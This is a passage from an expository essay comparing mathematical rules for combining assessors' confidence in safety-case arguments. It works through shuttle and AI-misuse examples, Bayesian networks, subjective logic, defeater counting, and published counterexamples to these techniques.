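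None of these researchers has compared a rule with assessors' overall verdicts on safety cases, as Burgess's parole table allowed others to do for prisoners. Such a comparison would require access to the cases, most of which developers keep confidential.

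## Rules for combining confidence across an argument

Researchers have nevertheless proposed many formulas for turning an assessor's confidence in the subclaims into confidence in the top claim. Some can be calculated by hand, while others need special software and many more judgments. The simplest can be applied with just the shuttle assessor's three ratings, which are 0.90 for the hazard list, 0.95 for mitigation and 0.60 for the tests.

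### Four simple rules

The doubt in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it, so the assessor's three doubts are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.40. Four simple rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the top claim | Assumption about dependence | Must every subclaim be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40) | 0.45 | None | Yes |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60 | 0.51 | Subclaims are independent | Yes |
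| Weakest subclaim | Lowest of the three | 0.60 | Doubts overlap as much as they can | Yes |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.60) / 3 | 0.82 | Each subclaim covers a separate, equal share of the possible problems | No |

If the top claim is true exactly when all three subclaims are true, the assessor's confidence in it should be between 0.45 and 0.60, however the subclaims depend on one another. It is 0.45 if no two subclaims could be false together, because the doubts about each then add up. It is 0.60 if the hazard list and the mitigation could fail only when the tests are also unrepresentative. Multiplying the three confidences gives a figure between these limits, which is exact if the subclaims are independent.

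The average, 0.82, is above the upper limit, so it can't be the probability that all three subclaims are true. It makes sense only if the top claim keeps some of its support when a subclaim fails.

Subclaims can together establish a claim without each being necessary. The shuttle might brake safely on real roads even if the tests did not represent them, so confidence in the top claim could reasonably be above 0.60. The sum of doubts would still give a valid lower limit, provided the three subclaims together establish the top claim.

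For a case with three subclaims, the sum of doubts is the total of the ratings minus 2, and the average is the same total divided by 3. Both are therefore unit-weight rules, and they rank such cases in the same order, except that the sum of doubts can't go below zero. A regulator who required an average of 0.90 for these cases would make the same decisions as one who required 0.70 under the sum of doubts. The two rules can rank cases differently when the cases have different numbers of subclaims. Ten subclaims rated 0.95 each have an average of 0.95, but the sum of doubts gives 0.50.

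Multiplying the ratings is equivalent to adding their logarithms with equal weights, so the product penalises uneven ratings more than the sum does. A shuttle with ratings of 0.45, 1 and 1 has the same total as the original, but its product is 0.45 instead of 0.51. The weakest-subclaim rule is stricter still, because strength on one subclaim cannot make up for weakness on another. Raising the hazard list's rating from 0.90 to 1 would leave the result at 0.60.

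### Seven components at 99.3%

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, recommended the product and sum-of-doubts rules for Assurance 2.0, their method of building and checking safety cases. Users first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that the subclaims at each step together entail the claim above. A step may also have a "side-claim", a condition that must be true for the reasoning to work. In an argument over hazards, for example, the side-claim would be that the developer has identified all of them. Users calculate confidence only after the argument passes this check.

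They defended the product by arguing that an assessor rates each subclaim assuming the rest of the argument is true. If the shuttle's 0.60 is already conditional on the hazard list being complete and the hazards being mitigated, multiplying the ratings gives the right answer even if the subclaims are not independent. Assessors may not make this assumption unless told to. The sum of doubts was for people who found the assumption too optimistic.

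Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to part of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. It had three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The system goes offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

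Each of the three subclaims needed one probability for its evidence and another for a side-claim. The step that joined the subclaims had its own side-claim, which brought the total to seven probabilities. Barrett and colleagues first tried illustrative values, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence. Multiplying all seven gave a confidence of 0.2. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave no confidence.

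Barrett and colleagues then asked how high the seven probabilities would have to be, if all were equal, for an overall confidence of 95%. Under the sum of doubts, 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is 0.99286. Under the product, p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 0.99270. Either way, each component needs about 99.3%. They thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve, given how poorly people understand frontier AI systems, and the whole safety case would contain many more components. Under the product, 70 components would need about 99.93% each. They added that even 95% might be too low for a system that could do serious harm.

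### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their rules

Both rules can make a more thorough case look worse, because adding any subclaim that is less than certain lowers the result. Removing one raises it, so the shuttle's developer could raise the product from 0.51 to 0.86 by dropping the subclaim about tests. The result also depends only on the ratings at the bottom of the argument, not on how the developer arranged the claims above them.

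Bloomfield and Rushby replied to this objection in 2024 that an argument with a missing branch would no longer be logically sound, so the developer would have to repair it and people would have to rate the changed parts again. They also warned that the absolute values "carry little significance" and recommended using the calculation to compare arguments, or parts of one argument.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low confidence figures for the top claim and depend little on the argument itself. They trace the problem to a difference between logic and probability. In logic, all subclaims are alike because each has to be true. But engineers divide a claim into subclaims for different reasons, and the reason affects how much confidence the subclaims provide together.

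Their new method starts from "concerns", the circumstances in which, as far as the assessor knows, the claim would be false. Each subclaim eliminates some of these concerns. Confidence in the claim measures how much of the total concern the subclaims together eliminate, with more likely concerns counting for more. The formula depends on how the concerns eliminated by different subclaims overlap.

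**Partitioned subclaims** each cover a separate concern, such as one hazard or operating condition. The assessor rates confidence in each subclaim within its own part, and the formula averages these ratings, weighted by each part's share of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying it by 99% confidence in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

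**Diverse subclaims** address the same concerns in different ways. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, a concern survives only if both miss it, so the doubts multiply (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005) and confidence rises to 99.5%. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but without assuming independence, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

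**Cumulative subclaims** build on one another, and all are necessary. The formula multiplies confidence in the first subclaim by confidence in the second given the first, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby put the cyber-misuse argument in this group because updating the safety case in time is useful only if monitoring has detected the attack. From estimates of 48%, 81% and 56% for the three subclaims, they get about 22%, before allowing for the side-claim. The old product rule gives the same figure. The new method does not relax the 99.3% requirement for this argument, because it still multiplies the confidence values of all seven components.

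They also consider subclaims that are *contained* in one another, so that one eliminates every concern that another eliminates. The combined rating is then the highest individual rating. They see little use for such arguments, except as a cautious limit when nobody can show that diverse subclaims are independent.

The choice of formula matters a great deal, as two sets of ratings show. The ratings in the third column are from Bloomfield and Rushby, who also supply the conditional probabilities for the cumulative case.

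| Relationship | Formula | Ratings of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 | Shuttle's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioned, equal shares | Average | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Diverse | 1 − product of doubts | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Contained | Highest rating | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cumulative | Product of conditional ratings | 0.76 | 0.51, if the ratings are already conditional |

Dawes showed that the exact weights in a sum hardly matter, but an assessor who chooses the wrong relationship between the parts of an argument can get a very different result. The same three ratings for the shuttle can give a confidence of 0.51 or 0.998, depending on the relationship chosen.

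The shuttle's subclaims fit the cumulative pattern best, because mitigating the listed hazards achieves little if the list is incomplete. But another engineer might reasonably treat the hazard list as a side-claim, and the design reviews and the road tests as two diverse ways to show that the shuttle deals with its hazards. With the same ratings, the combined confidence would then be 0.90 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.40), or 0.88. The decision to run the shuttle could then depend on which structure the assessor accepted.

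Even Bloomfield and Rushby's examples show how hard the choice can be. In one, confidence in a program's correctness rests on a correct specification (99%), passed tests (97%) and a correct way of telling whether a test has passed (92%). They average these figures to get 96%, whereas multiplying them would give 88%. Passing a test means little if nobody can tell a pass from a failure, and they acknowledge that the average ignores how these subclaims depend on one another. They use the example to introduce a more elaborate method.

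The treatment of side-claims can also produce the odd result that two methods give less confidence than one. In the example of testing and code analysis, 90% confidence that the two are adequately diverse and independent lowers the combined figure from 99.5% to 89.5%, which is below the 95% from testing alone. If the side-claim is only about independence, its failure should remove the benefit of the second method, not all the support from both.

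The new method does help the practitioners who could not say what a confidence of 0.82 meant. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest estimating the risk twice, once assuming the argument is right and once assuming it is wrong, and weighting the two estimates by confidence in the argument. Suppose the shuttle would injure someone 0.1 times per million kilometres if its safety argument is right, and 10 times if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.82, the expected rate is 0.82 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 10, or about 1.9 injuries per million kilometres. At 0.87 it is about 1.4, roughly a quarter lower. But nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, and the risk in that case is harder to estimate.

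### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network models dependence directly, so people don't have to choose among a few standard patterns. Each claim or other uncertain fact is a node, and arrows show which nodes affect which. Someone estimates each node's probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Software can then calculate the probability of any node given what people know about the others.

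The shuttle provides a small invented example. Suppose the developer used one survey of the route both to draw up the hazard list and to design the tests, and the assessor is 90% sure that the survey is accurate. If it is, the list is complete with probability 0.96 and the tests are representative with probability 0.65. If it isn't, the probabilities are 0.36 and 0.15. These figures reproduce the original ratings of 0.90 for the list and 0.60 for the tests. The probability that both subclaims are true is

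0.90 × 0.96 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.36 × 0.15 = 0.567

Multiplying the two ratings gives 0.54, and including the 0.95 for mitigation lowers this to 0.51. Accounting for the shared survey raises the result slightly, back to 0.54, because the two subclaims tend to be true together or false together. The assessor had to provide five numbers to learn this, where two had been enough before.

Analysts can also use a network to answer questions that they can't answer with the simple rules. Bloomfield and Rushby model software testing with nodes for the specification, the system, the method of judging test results (the "oracle") and the test outcome. They report that an incorrect system would pass its tests 33% of the time, and trace much of the problem to a poor oracle. They then add a node for how testable the specification is. If the developer tests only when testability is high, the figure falls to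 13%.

The probabilities printed with the example give about 14% and 8% instead of these results, so the network in the software must have differed from the printed tables in at least one entry. The example's lesson still holds, and Bloomfield and Rushby say they invented the inputs. But finding this discrepancy takes a page of arithmetic, whereas a reader could find a mistake in the shuttle's product within seconds.

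Software can't derive such a network from the argument's diagram alone, because the diagram doesn't show how subclaims depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby write that building one "requires a creative act". They recommend networks only for steps with complex dependencies, and recommend their simpler formulas for other steps.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single rating of 0.60 can reflect either plenty of mixed evidence or almost no evidence. Two families of methods distinguish these cases.

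In Dempster–Shafer theory, a person divides a total belief of 1 among the possible answers and may leave some uncommitted. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, illustrate this with an indicator light. Someone might assign 0.2 to the light being on and 0.5 to it being off, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Their belief that it is on could rise from 0.2 to 0.5 if they assigned all the uncommitted belief to that answer.

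To apply the theory to safety cases, Guiochet and colleagues assume that no item at the bottom of the argument counts against the claim above it, so each item has only confidence and uncertainty. If two items independently support a claim, with confidence of 0.50 and 0.75, the remaining uncertainty is 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the combined confidence is 0.875. Each link also has a weight for how well the item supports the claim. With weights of 0.8, the two items contribute 0.40 and 0.60, and the combined confidence falls to 0.76. When the weights are 1, the calculation is the same as Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for diverse subclaims.

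For subclaims that are needed together, Guiochet and colleagues ran several simulations and devised their own formula to produce the trends they considered relevant. This is a sensible way to design a formula, but matching their intuitions doesn't show that the formula is accurate.

Conflicting evidence is harder to combine. Suppose one reviewer puts 0.6 on a claim being true and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, while another puts 0.5 on true and 0.2 on false and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The standard Dempster rule discards the contradictory portion (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12) and scales up the rest, giving a combined belief of 0.68 / 0.88, or 0.77, that the claim is true. Researchers have proposed many other rules that treat the conflict differently. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that the question is unsettled, and they consider Dempster-Shafer theory a poor fit for the reasoning steps in a safety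 argument.

Subjective logic is a related method with a richer set of operations. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a base rate, which is the probability someone would assign without any evidence. Herd and colleagues calculate opinions from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

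Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and Zacchi (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply these formulas to a program that detects traffic cones. The program found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add uncertainty by hand, because the counts don't show whether the test data were good enough. The shuttle's assessor has the same problem: thousands of successful stops would make the calculated uncertainty tiny, even if the test track was unrepresentative.

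Herd and colleagues, in their paper on compositional semantics, calculate confidence in a conclusion from confidence in its premise by assigning two opinions to each inference, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and another if it is false. In their worked example, the first opinion has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and the second is complete disbelief. Evidence with a belief of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.10 then gives the claim above it a belief of 0.86 (0.90 × 0.95, rounded) and an uncertainty of 0.14. Other operations combine subclaims that are all necessary, subclaims of which one is enough, and independent evidence for the same claim.

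When the example's three items of evidence are mixed, the top claim gets a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even with complete belief in all three items, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, because the inferences themselves are uncertain. Reporting uncertainty separately lets a regulator see that more evidence might settle the 0.21, whereas the 0.05 reflects evidence against the claim. But the operations for necessary subclaims and for accumulating evidence assume that the opinions rest on separate evidence. Herd and colleagues concede that real arguments often violate this assumption, for example when several measurements come from the same data set.

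### Counting resolved defeaters

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) use what they call Baconian probability instead of probabilities of this kind. It depends on how many defeaters, or reasons for doubt, people have identified and how many they have eliminated. The measure draws on Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a hypothesis grows as people find reasons to doubt it and eliminate them.

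Suppose a safety argument claims that a shuttle brakes safely because it passed its tests. Three kinds of defeater could weaken this argument. A *rebutting* defeater, such as a trial in which the shuttle failed to stop, contradicts the claim. An *undermining* defeater, such as a discovery that the test logs came from another vehicle, casts doubt on a premise. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the inference. For example, the shuttle may have passed every test, but tests on a dry track don't show how it brakes in the rain.

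If the shuttle's reviewers found ten defeaters and the developer eliminated eight, the score would be eight out of ten. Every defeater counts equally, so this is a unit-weight rule with yes-or-no cues. Its weakness is that the list is never complete, as Goodenough and colleagues point out. A score of four out of four might only mean that the reviewers stopped early. If the shuttle's reviewers kept looking and found two more defeaters, the score would fall to eight out of twelve, although the shuttle would be no more dangerous.

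Under the stricter rule in Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves a claim unsupported, along with every claim that relies on it, up to the top claim. Two open defeaters would therefore leave the shuttle's top claim unsupported, however many others the developer had eliminated. The developer can avoid this by showing that each remaining doubt poses negligible risk and openly accepting it. But small doubts can add up. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report, ten minor doubts left over from automatic code analysis might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

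### Which of these are simple explicit rules?

The methods differ greatly in how many judgments they need. For the shuttle's top claim and three subclaims, the approximate numbers are as follows:

| Method | Judgments for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Unit-weight sum or average | 3 ratings |
| Sum of doubts, product or weakest subclaim | 3 ratings |
| Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas of 2025 | 4 to 6 numbers, and the choice of formula |
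| Guiochet and colleagues' weights | 3 ratings and 3 weights |
| Bayesian network with the shared survey | 6 probabilities, and the design of the network |
| Subjective logic | 5 opinions, or at least 10 numbers |
| Resolved defeaters | 1 yes-or-no judgment per defeater, and a search for defeaters |

The count for Bloomfield and Rushby includes one side-claim and, for partitioned subclaims, two weights, since the third follows from the others. The count for subjective logic applies when the assessor leaves every base rate at 0.5. The count for a Bayesian network can grow much faster than the others. A claim that depends on three yes-or-no subclaims needs a table of eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024, unless the assessor makes a simplifying assumption.

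Meehl considered a rule mechanical if its inputs determined the verdict, even if it had many inputs and some were subjective. The electroshock scale was one example. The four simple rules meet this standard if the regulator also sets a threshold in advance. A rule that rejects every case with an unresolved defeater meets it too. None of these rules is actuarial, because their weights don't come from past outcomes.

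The more elaborate methods also calculate mechanically, but they leave important choices to people who have already seen the case. Someone has to decide whether the shuttle's subclaims are diverse or cumulative, or which arrows to draw in a network. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow the developer or assessor to multiply the result of any step by a further factor at their discretion. An assessor who already likes the shuttle could adjust these choices until the figure matched that impression. The last step of Herd and colleagues' procedure is to revise the argument and repeat the calculation "until satisfactory confidence is reached". That is reasonable advice for a developer improving a safety case, but a regulator who followed it would not be applying a fixed rule.

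A regulator could make these methods more mechanical by making the choices in advance. For driverless shuttles, it might publish a standard argument with its subclaims, how they relate, any weights and the threshold, and forbid adjustments. Assessors would then provide only the ratings. This would work best for similar systems, and less well for the novel ones for which Diemert and colleagues consider safety cases most useful.

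An equally weighted sum has a drawback too, because it doesn't give a probability. In the studies that Dawes reviewed, it only had to put people in roughly the right order, because researchers judged it by its correlation with outcomes. Most formulas for safety arguments are meant to give the probability that the top claim is true, which is harder. An unweighted total of 2.45 can help a regulator rank shuttles that have the same three subclaims, but it can't show that any of them is safe enough. The regulator would still have to justify the threshold.

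## When a high score hides a broken argument

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the strong parts of a safety argument can make up for a broken part in the total score. This does little harm in parole or hiring, but excellent evidence about the hazards on the shuttle's list doesn't show that the shuttle is safe from a hazard missing from the list.

### Where strengths can offset weaknesses

Some parts of a safety argument compensate for one another. Two independent tests of the same brakes can cover each other's gaps. The risks from separate hazards also add up, so a developer who promises at most one injury per million kilometres can accept slightly more risk from one hazard if the others cause less. But if one hazard alone causes five injuries per million kilometres, the developer cannot keep that promise even by eliminating all the others.

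A sum of confidence ratings has no such limit. Suppose two shuttles each face twenty hazards, and an assessor rates their confidence that each hazard is under control. Shuttle A gets 0.95 for every hazard, while Shuttle B gets 0.99 for nineteen and 0.05 for the last.

| Rule | Shuttle A | Shuttle B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Sum of doubts | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest subclaim | 0.95 | 0.05 |

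Averaging gives A and B almost the same score, although the assessor is nearly certain that B has an uncontrolled hazard. The weakest-subclaim rule gives them very different scores, but it would give A 0.95 whether A had two hazards or two hundred.

When ratings mostly rise and fall together, all these rules rank cases similarly, which is why Dawes could treat the exact weights as unimportant. The rankings differ when one part of a case is far worse than the rest. Such cases may be uncommon, but finding them is a major purpose of a safety review.

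### Counterexamples to nine techniques

Graydon and Holloway looked for failures of this kind in the 12 techniques they reviewed. They reproduced the worked example each technique's developers had published, then made the smallest changes they could to get an implausible answer. They kept the developers' own weights and formulas so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the technique. They found counterexamples for nine techniques, all the ones they could properly test. Of the other three papers, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example in the third was too unclear to vary.

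In six techniques, good evidence for some claims hid missing or contrary evidence. One, by Ayoub and colleagues, averages the support for the claims that each hazard was dealt with. With 21 hazards and decent evidence for each claim, the overall score was 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the proof that one hazard had been eliminated was worthless because someone had entered the wrong premises into the proof software. They cut the support for that claim from 0.80 to 0.05. The overall score fell only to 0.77, and the argument still passed.

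More sophisticated mathematics did not prevent this. Zeng, Lu and Zhong illustrated their technique, which uses Dempster–Shafer theory, with engine software that had four safety requirements. When all four had strong support, the technique assigned 99% of belief to "very high confidence". When one had almost no support, it still assigned 97%. In a Bayesian network by Denney, Pai and Habli, an aircraft's airspeed sensor was one of several supports for the top claim. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the sensor had been failing more often than its limit allowed, the most likely rating for the top claim slipped from "high" to "medium".

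An analyst who sees a high total may decide not to investigate the failed test behind it. Graydon and Holloway don't think this necessarily rules out a technique, but they conclude that nobody should rely on the calculated figure alone to tell whether a safety case has problems.

The scores from three techniques also depended on how the engineers had divided up the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the objection with two subclaims rated 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the developer splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each rated 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Graydon and Holloway applied a technique by Yamamoto that scores claims from −2 to 2. They gave nine hazards the maximum score. The only evidence about a tenth was the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably wasn't under control. The top claim scored 1.85, or "strongly satisfied". When they described the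 nine hazards as a single broad one, the top claim scored 1.25, or "satisfied", although the system and the evidence were the same.

Their most extreme example appears to contain an arithmetic error. They report that merging 19 of the 21 hazards in Ayoub's argument, with the worthless proof still in it, lowers the score from 0.765 to 0.079 and makes the argument unacceptable. But 0.079 is the sum of the three remaining ratings divided by 21. The technique requires dividing by three, which gives 0.555, and the argument would still pass the test they were using. The score does depend on an arbitrary choice, but much less than they thought.

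In another counterexample, a rule loses information by scoring cues separately. The SERENE project's manual estimates safety from the frequency and severity of failures. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The worst failure is among the rarest in the first system and the most common in the second. The second system has at least 100,000 times the risk of the first, yet the SERENE model gives both the same result because it leaves out which severity goes with which frequency. A parole table can usually ignore such pairings, since a steady job is a good sign whatever the man's offence.

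The last example is about the hazard list itself. A Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when confidence in the completeness of its hazard list was 85%. Raising the latter to 99.9% gave 90.0%, and cutting it to 0.1% gave 86.4%. (In Bloomfield and Rushby's retelling the lowest value is 0.01%, which makes no visible difference.) All three results fit a simple formula:

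confidence in safety = 0.90 × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list)

Even total distrust of the list therefore lowers the confidence by at most 4%. This is because of a table of probabilities that Zhao and colleagues themselves called "very arbitrary". Anyone could replace those numbers, so the example counts against this particular network more than against Bayesian networks in general. It also shows how easily a harmless-looking entry can leave a vital subclaim with almost no effect on the overall confidence.

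### The reply that logic comes first

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They reply that the soundness check in Assurance 2.0 would catch such a subclaim before anyone calculated a number. An assessor would surely not accept a subclaim as true if confidence in it were very low, so the claims above it would have no support, and the review would stop until the developer had repaired the case. Evidence against a claim would also come up before the calculation, as a defeater.

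This reply answers the extreme examples, because neither Shuttle B nor the system with the worthless proof would reach the averaging stage. But the same check would protect any of the 12 techniques just as well. Ayoub's average would look sensible if somebody had already removed every argument with a broken part. The reply is therefore a reason to use the check, but it gives little reason to prefer one formula to another.

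The check also requires judgment. Bloomfield and Rushby count a subclaim as true if an assessor can accept it without any serious remaining doubt, but they give no rating below which it stops being true. Nobody would accept a subclaim rated 0.05, but the shuttle's subclaim about its tests, rated 0.60, is much harder to judge. If the assessor calls it true, the case goes forward and the three ratings average 0.82. If the assessor calls it unsupported, the case goes back to the developer. The assessor therefore makes the most important decision without the formula, and in Meehl's terms that decision is holistic.

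Bloomfield and Rushby would probably accept this description, because they want numbers to supplement a logical review. They point out that reviewers who can only mark subclaims true or false can't record that one accepted subclaim is shakier than the others, and that a calculation can draw attention to it. This is a useful role for a formula, but it differs from the role of Burgess's table.

Their answer on splitting subclaims is less convincing. They call the example contrived because arguments usually divide along natural lines. They add that confidence in the parts will adjust, since dividing a test campaign into ten smaller ones means each justifies less confidence than the whole. That is true when all the tests bear on one claim, but not when a claim about several hazards is split into one claim per hazard. Anyone who is 95% sure that a shuttle can handle all ten dangers must be at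 least 95% sure that it can handle any one of them, so the ratings of the parts can only stay the same or rise.

Their own formula for partitioned subclaims gives the better answer, since it weights each part by its share of the risk. If the original subclaim covered half the risk, its ten pieces cover 5% each, and the result stays at 72.5% however many pieces there are. But this gives up the equal weights that made the rules Dawes recommended so convenient. Equal weights worked for students because the researchers used the same ten measures for everyone. In a safety case, the author chooses the number of subclaims, which under equal weights also determines how much each one counts.

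### Whether an implausible answer counts against a rule

Graydon and Holloway reject a result when it conflicts with what a sensible engineer would conclude. This may seem unfair, because it assumes that intuition is right, and Meehl asked whether sensible people's conclusions are better than a rule's. A prison psychiatrist might have found it implausible that 21 equally weighted points could do his job.

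Several of the counterexamples hold without that assumption. If the score changes when someone redescribes the same hazards, at least one of the two scores is wrong. The SERENE model gives the same answer for two systems with hugely different risks, which is wrong by ordinary arithmetic. The top claim in Ayoub's example is that *all* the identified hazards have been dealt with, so if the scores are meant as probabilities and the support for one hazard is really 0.05, the top claim's score cannot correctly be 0.77.

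In another case, the intuition looks doubtful. Graydon and Holloway criticise Cyra and Górski's technique, which multiplies ratings, for turning small doubts into large ones. In their example of twenty hazards, the assessor is sure that four are under control, has very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about three. The technique gives very low confidence that the system is safe, which they find implausible. But small doubts do accumulate. If each hazard independently had a 95% chance of being under control, the chance that all twenty were would be only 36%.

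People tend to overestimate the chance that several likely things will all turn out true. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was 50% red, or seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most chose the seven draws, although their chance of success was 48% instead of 50%. An assessor who feels comfortable about a system with twenty well-supported hazards may be making the same mistake. Graydon and Holloway's stronger complaint is that the technique produced the same result for a system in which the claim about one hazard had almost no support and the other nineteen claims were certain, although a regulator would want to treat the two systems differently.

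The hazard-list example depends on what "confidence" means. When nobody trusts the hazard list, 86% is absurd as a measure of how well the argument supports its conclusion, but not as the probability that the system is safe, since most systems of that type might be safe regardless of their paperwork. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply instead, so 0.01% confidence in the list gives 0.009% confidence in safety, which they consider appropriate. But they define confidence as the probability that a claim is true, so their figure means that a system with a poor hazard list is almost certainly unsafe, which is at least as hard to believe as the 86%.

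A rule could also give absurd answers occasionally and still make fewer mistakes than people do. Graydon and Holloway concede this but reply that only studies of typical analysts judging typical arguments could show that a rule does better, and nobody can yet score such verdicts against outcomes. Their counterexamples show that no one should trust these techniques in every case, but not how often real safety cases contain the patterns that cause trouble.

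Average accuracy is a poor standard in any case. If most systems are safe, a rule that approves every safety case will usually be right and still miss every broken argument. A rule that fails mainly on arguments with one broken part makes the mistakes that do the most harm.

### Pass-or-fail rules

A regulator could make the soundness check mechanical by setting a minimum rating in advance and rejecting any case with a subclaim rated below it. With a minimum of 0.90, shuttle A passes and shuttle B fails. The original shuttle also fails, because the rating for its tests is below 0.90 and higher ratings elsewhere can't make up for that.

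Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose a stricter version with no numbers in it. An assessor marks each claim at the bottom of the argument as true, false or uncertain. To count as true or false, a claim needs evidence that meets four conditions:

- The evidence points consistently one way, there is enough of it, and someone has looked for evidence against the claim.
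- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified it.
- The methods behind it are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

If the evidence for a claim falls short, the assessor may still treat the claim as an assumption, provided that someone can enforce it or would notice if it stopped being true. Otherwise, the assessor marks it uncertain. Fixed tables then determine the mark for each higher claim from the marks below it, and one uncertain claim is enough to make the top claim uncertain.

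Under the rule, if the justification for a step of reasoning is false or uncertain, the conclusion becomes uncertain regardless of the subclaims. The distrusted hazard list therefore makes the conclusion "uncertain", which is accurate, whereas 86% confidence is too high and 0.009% too low. Hafver and colleagues mention a version with probabilities, in which a worthless justification would leave confidence at 50%, but they warn against using it because the number would look more precise than the knowledge behind it.

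Their example is a program that looks for cracks in photographs of structures, and the claim is that it does as well as an expert who inspects the structure close up. Strong evidence showed that the program matched experts who looked at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs. Nobody had settled this doubt, so the top claim was assessed as uncertain. An average would have mostly reflected the good test results.

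Splitting a hazard does not help a developer much under this rule, because ten true claims count for no more than one, and if a claim is uncertain, at least one of its parts should be too. But people still decide which claims are true, and Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases. Each rating also matters much more than it would in a sum. Errors in different cues tend to cancel when a rule adds them up, which is part of the reason sums predict so well, but they accumulate when every claim has to pass. If an assessor wrongly marks a sound claim as uncertain 5% of the time, a case with twenty sound claims has a 64% chance of failing.

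A strict pass-or-fail rule seems better suited than any total score to deciding which safety arguments need more work. It would fail many safe systems, but a regulator might tolerate that if failing only means a second look. Hafver and colleagues intend an uncertain result to send people back to improve the argument. If the rule were the sole basis for final rejections, those safe systems would be turned down.

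### Quality scores for clinical trials

Medical researchers have tried both kinds of rule on a similar task. When they pool the results of clinical trials, they have to decide how far to trust each one. Many used to give trials points for good practice, such as assigning patients to treatments at random, and then gave more attention to the trials with high totals.

*The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (Jüni, Witschi and colleagues, 1999) applied 25 such scales to the same 17 trials, which compared a newer form of the drug heparin with the standard form for preventing blood clots after surgery. Each scale was used to divide the trials into high and low quality, and the newer drug's effect was then examined in each group. Under six scales, the newer drug was better in the low-quality trials but no better in the high-quality ones. Under seven, the reverse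 was true. The remaining twelve showed little difference between the groups. A reviewer who relied only on high-quality trials could therefore have recommended the newer drug or dismissed it, depending on the scale.

This doesn't contradict Dawes, who varied the weights on a fixed set of cues, whereas the 25 scales counted different things. Some of their items had little to do with whether a trial's result was biased. The total scores were not significantly related to the size of the effect, but one component was. When the people who checked for clots knew which drug a patient had received, the trials exaggerated the benefit by about 35% on average. That estimate was very uncertain and came from one small group of trials, but it shows how a total score can hide the one item that matters.

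Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, advised its reviewers against such totals. With its risk-of-bias tool, introduced in 2008, reviewers judge separately each way a trial could mislead. A 2019 revision, RoB 2, has five domains, including how the trial assigned patients to treatments and how it handled missing results. Reviewers answer set questions, and an algorithm proposes a rating for each domain, which the reviewers may override. The overall rating can be no better than the worst domain rating. The tool thus replaces a compensatory total with something close to the weakest-subclaim rule.

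Reviewers still disagreed after the change. Minozzi and colleagues reported in 2020 that raters using RoB 2 reached a kappa of only 0.16 on the overall rating, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Under a worst-domain rule, any disagreement about the worst domain carries into the overall rating, so a safety regulator that adopted such a rule should expect similar problems unless it trained its assessors carefully.

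### Writing to the rule

A prisoner could not raise his Burgess score by changing his age or his past offence. But the developer of a shuttle writes the whole safety case and, once the scoring rule is public, can see how each choice about setting out the argument will affect the score.

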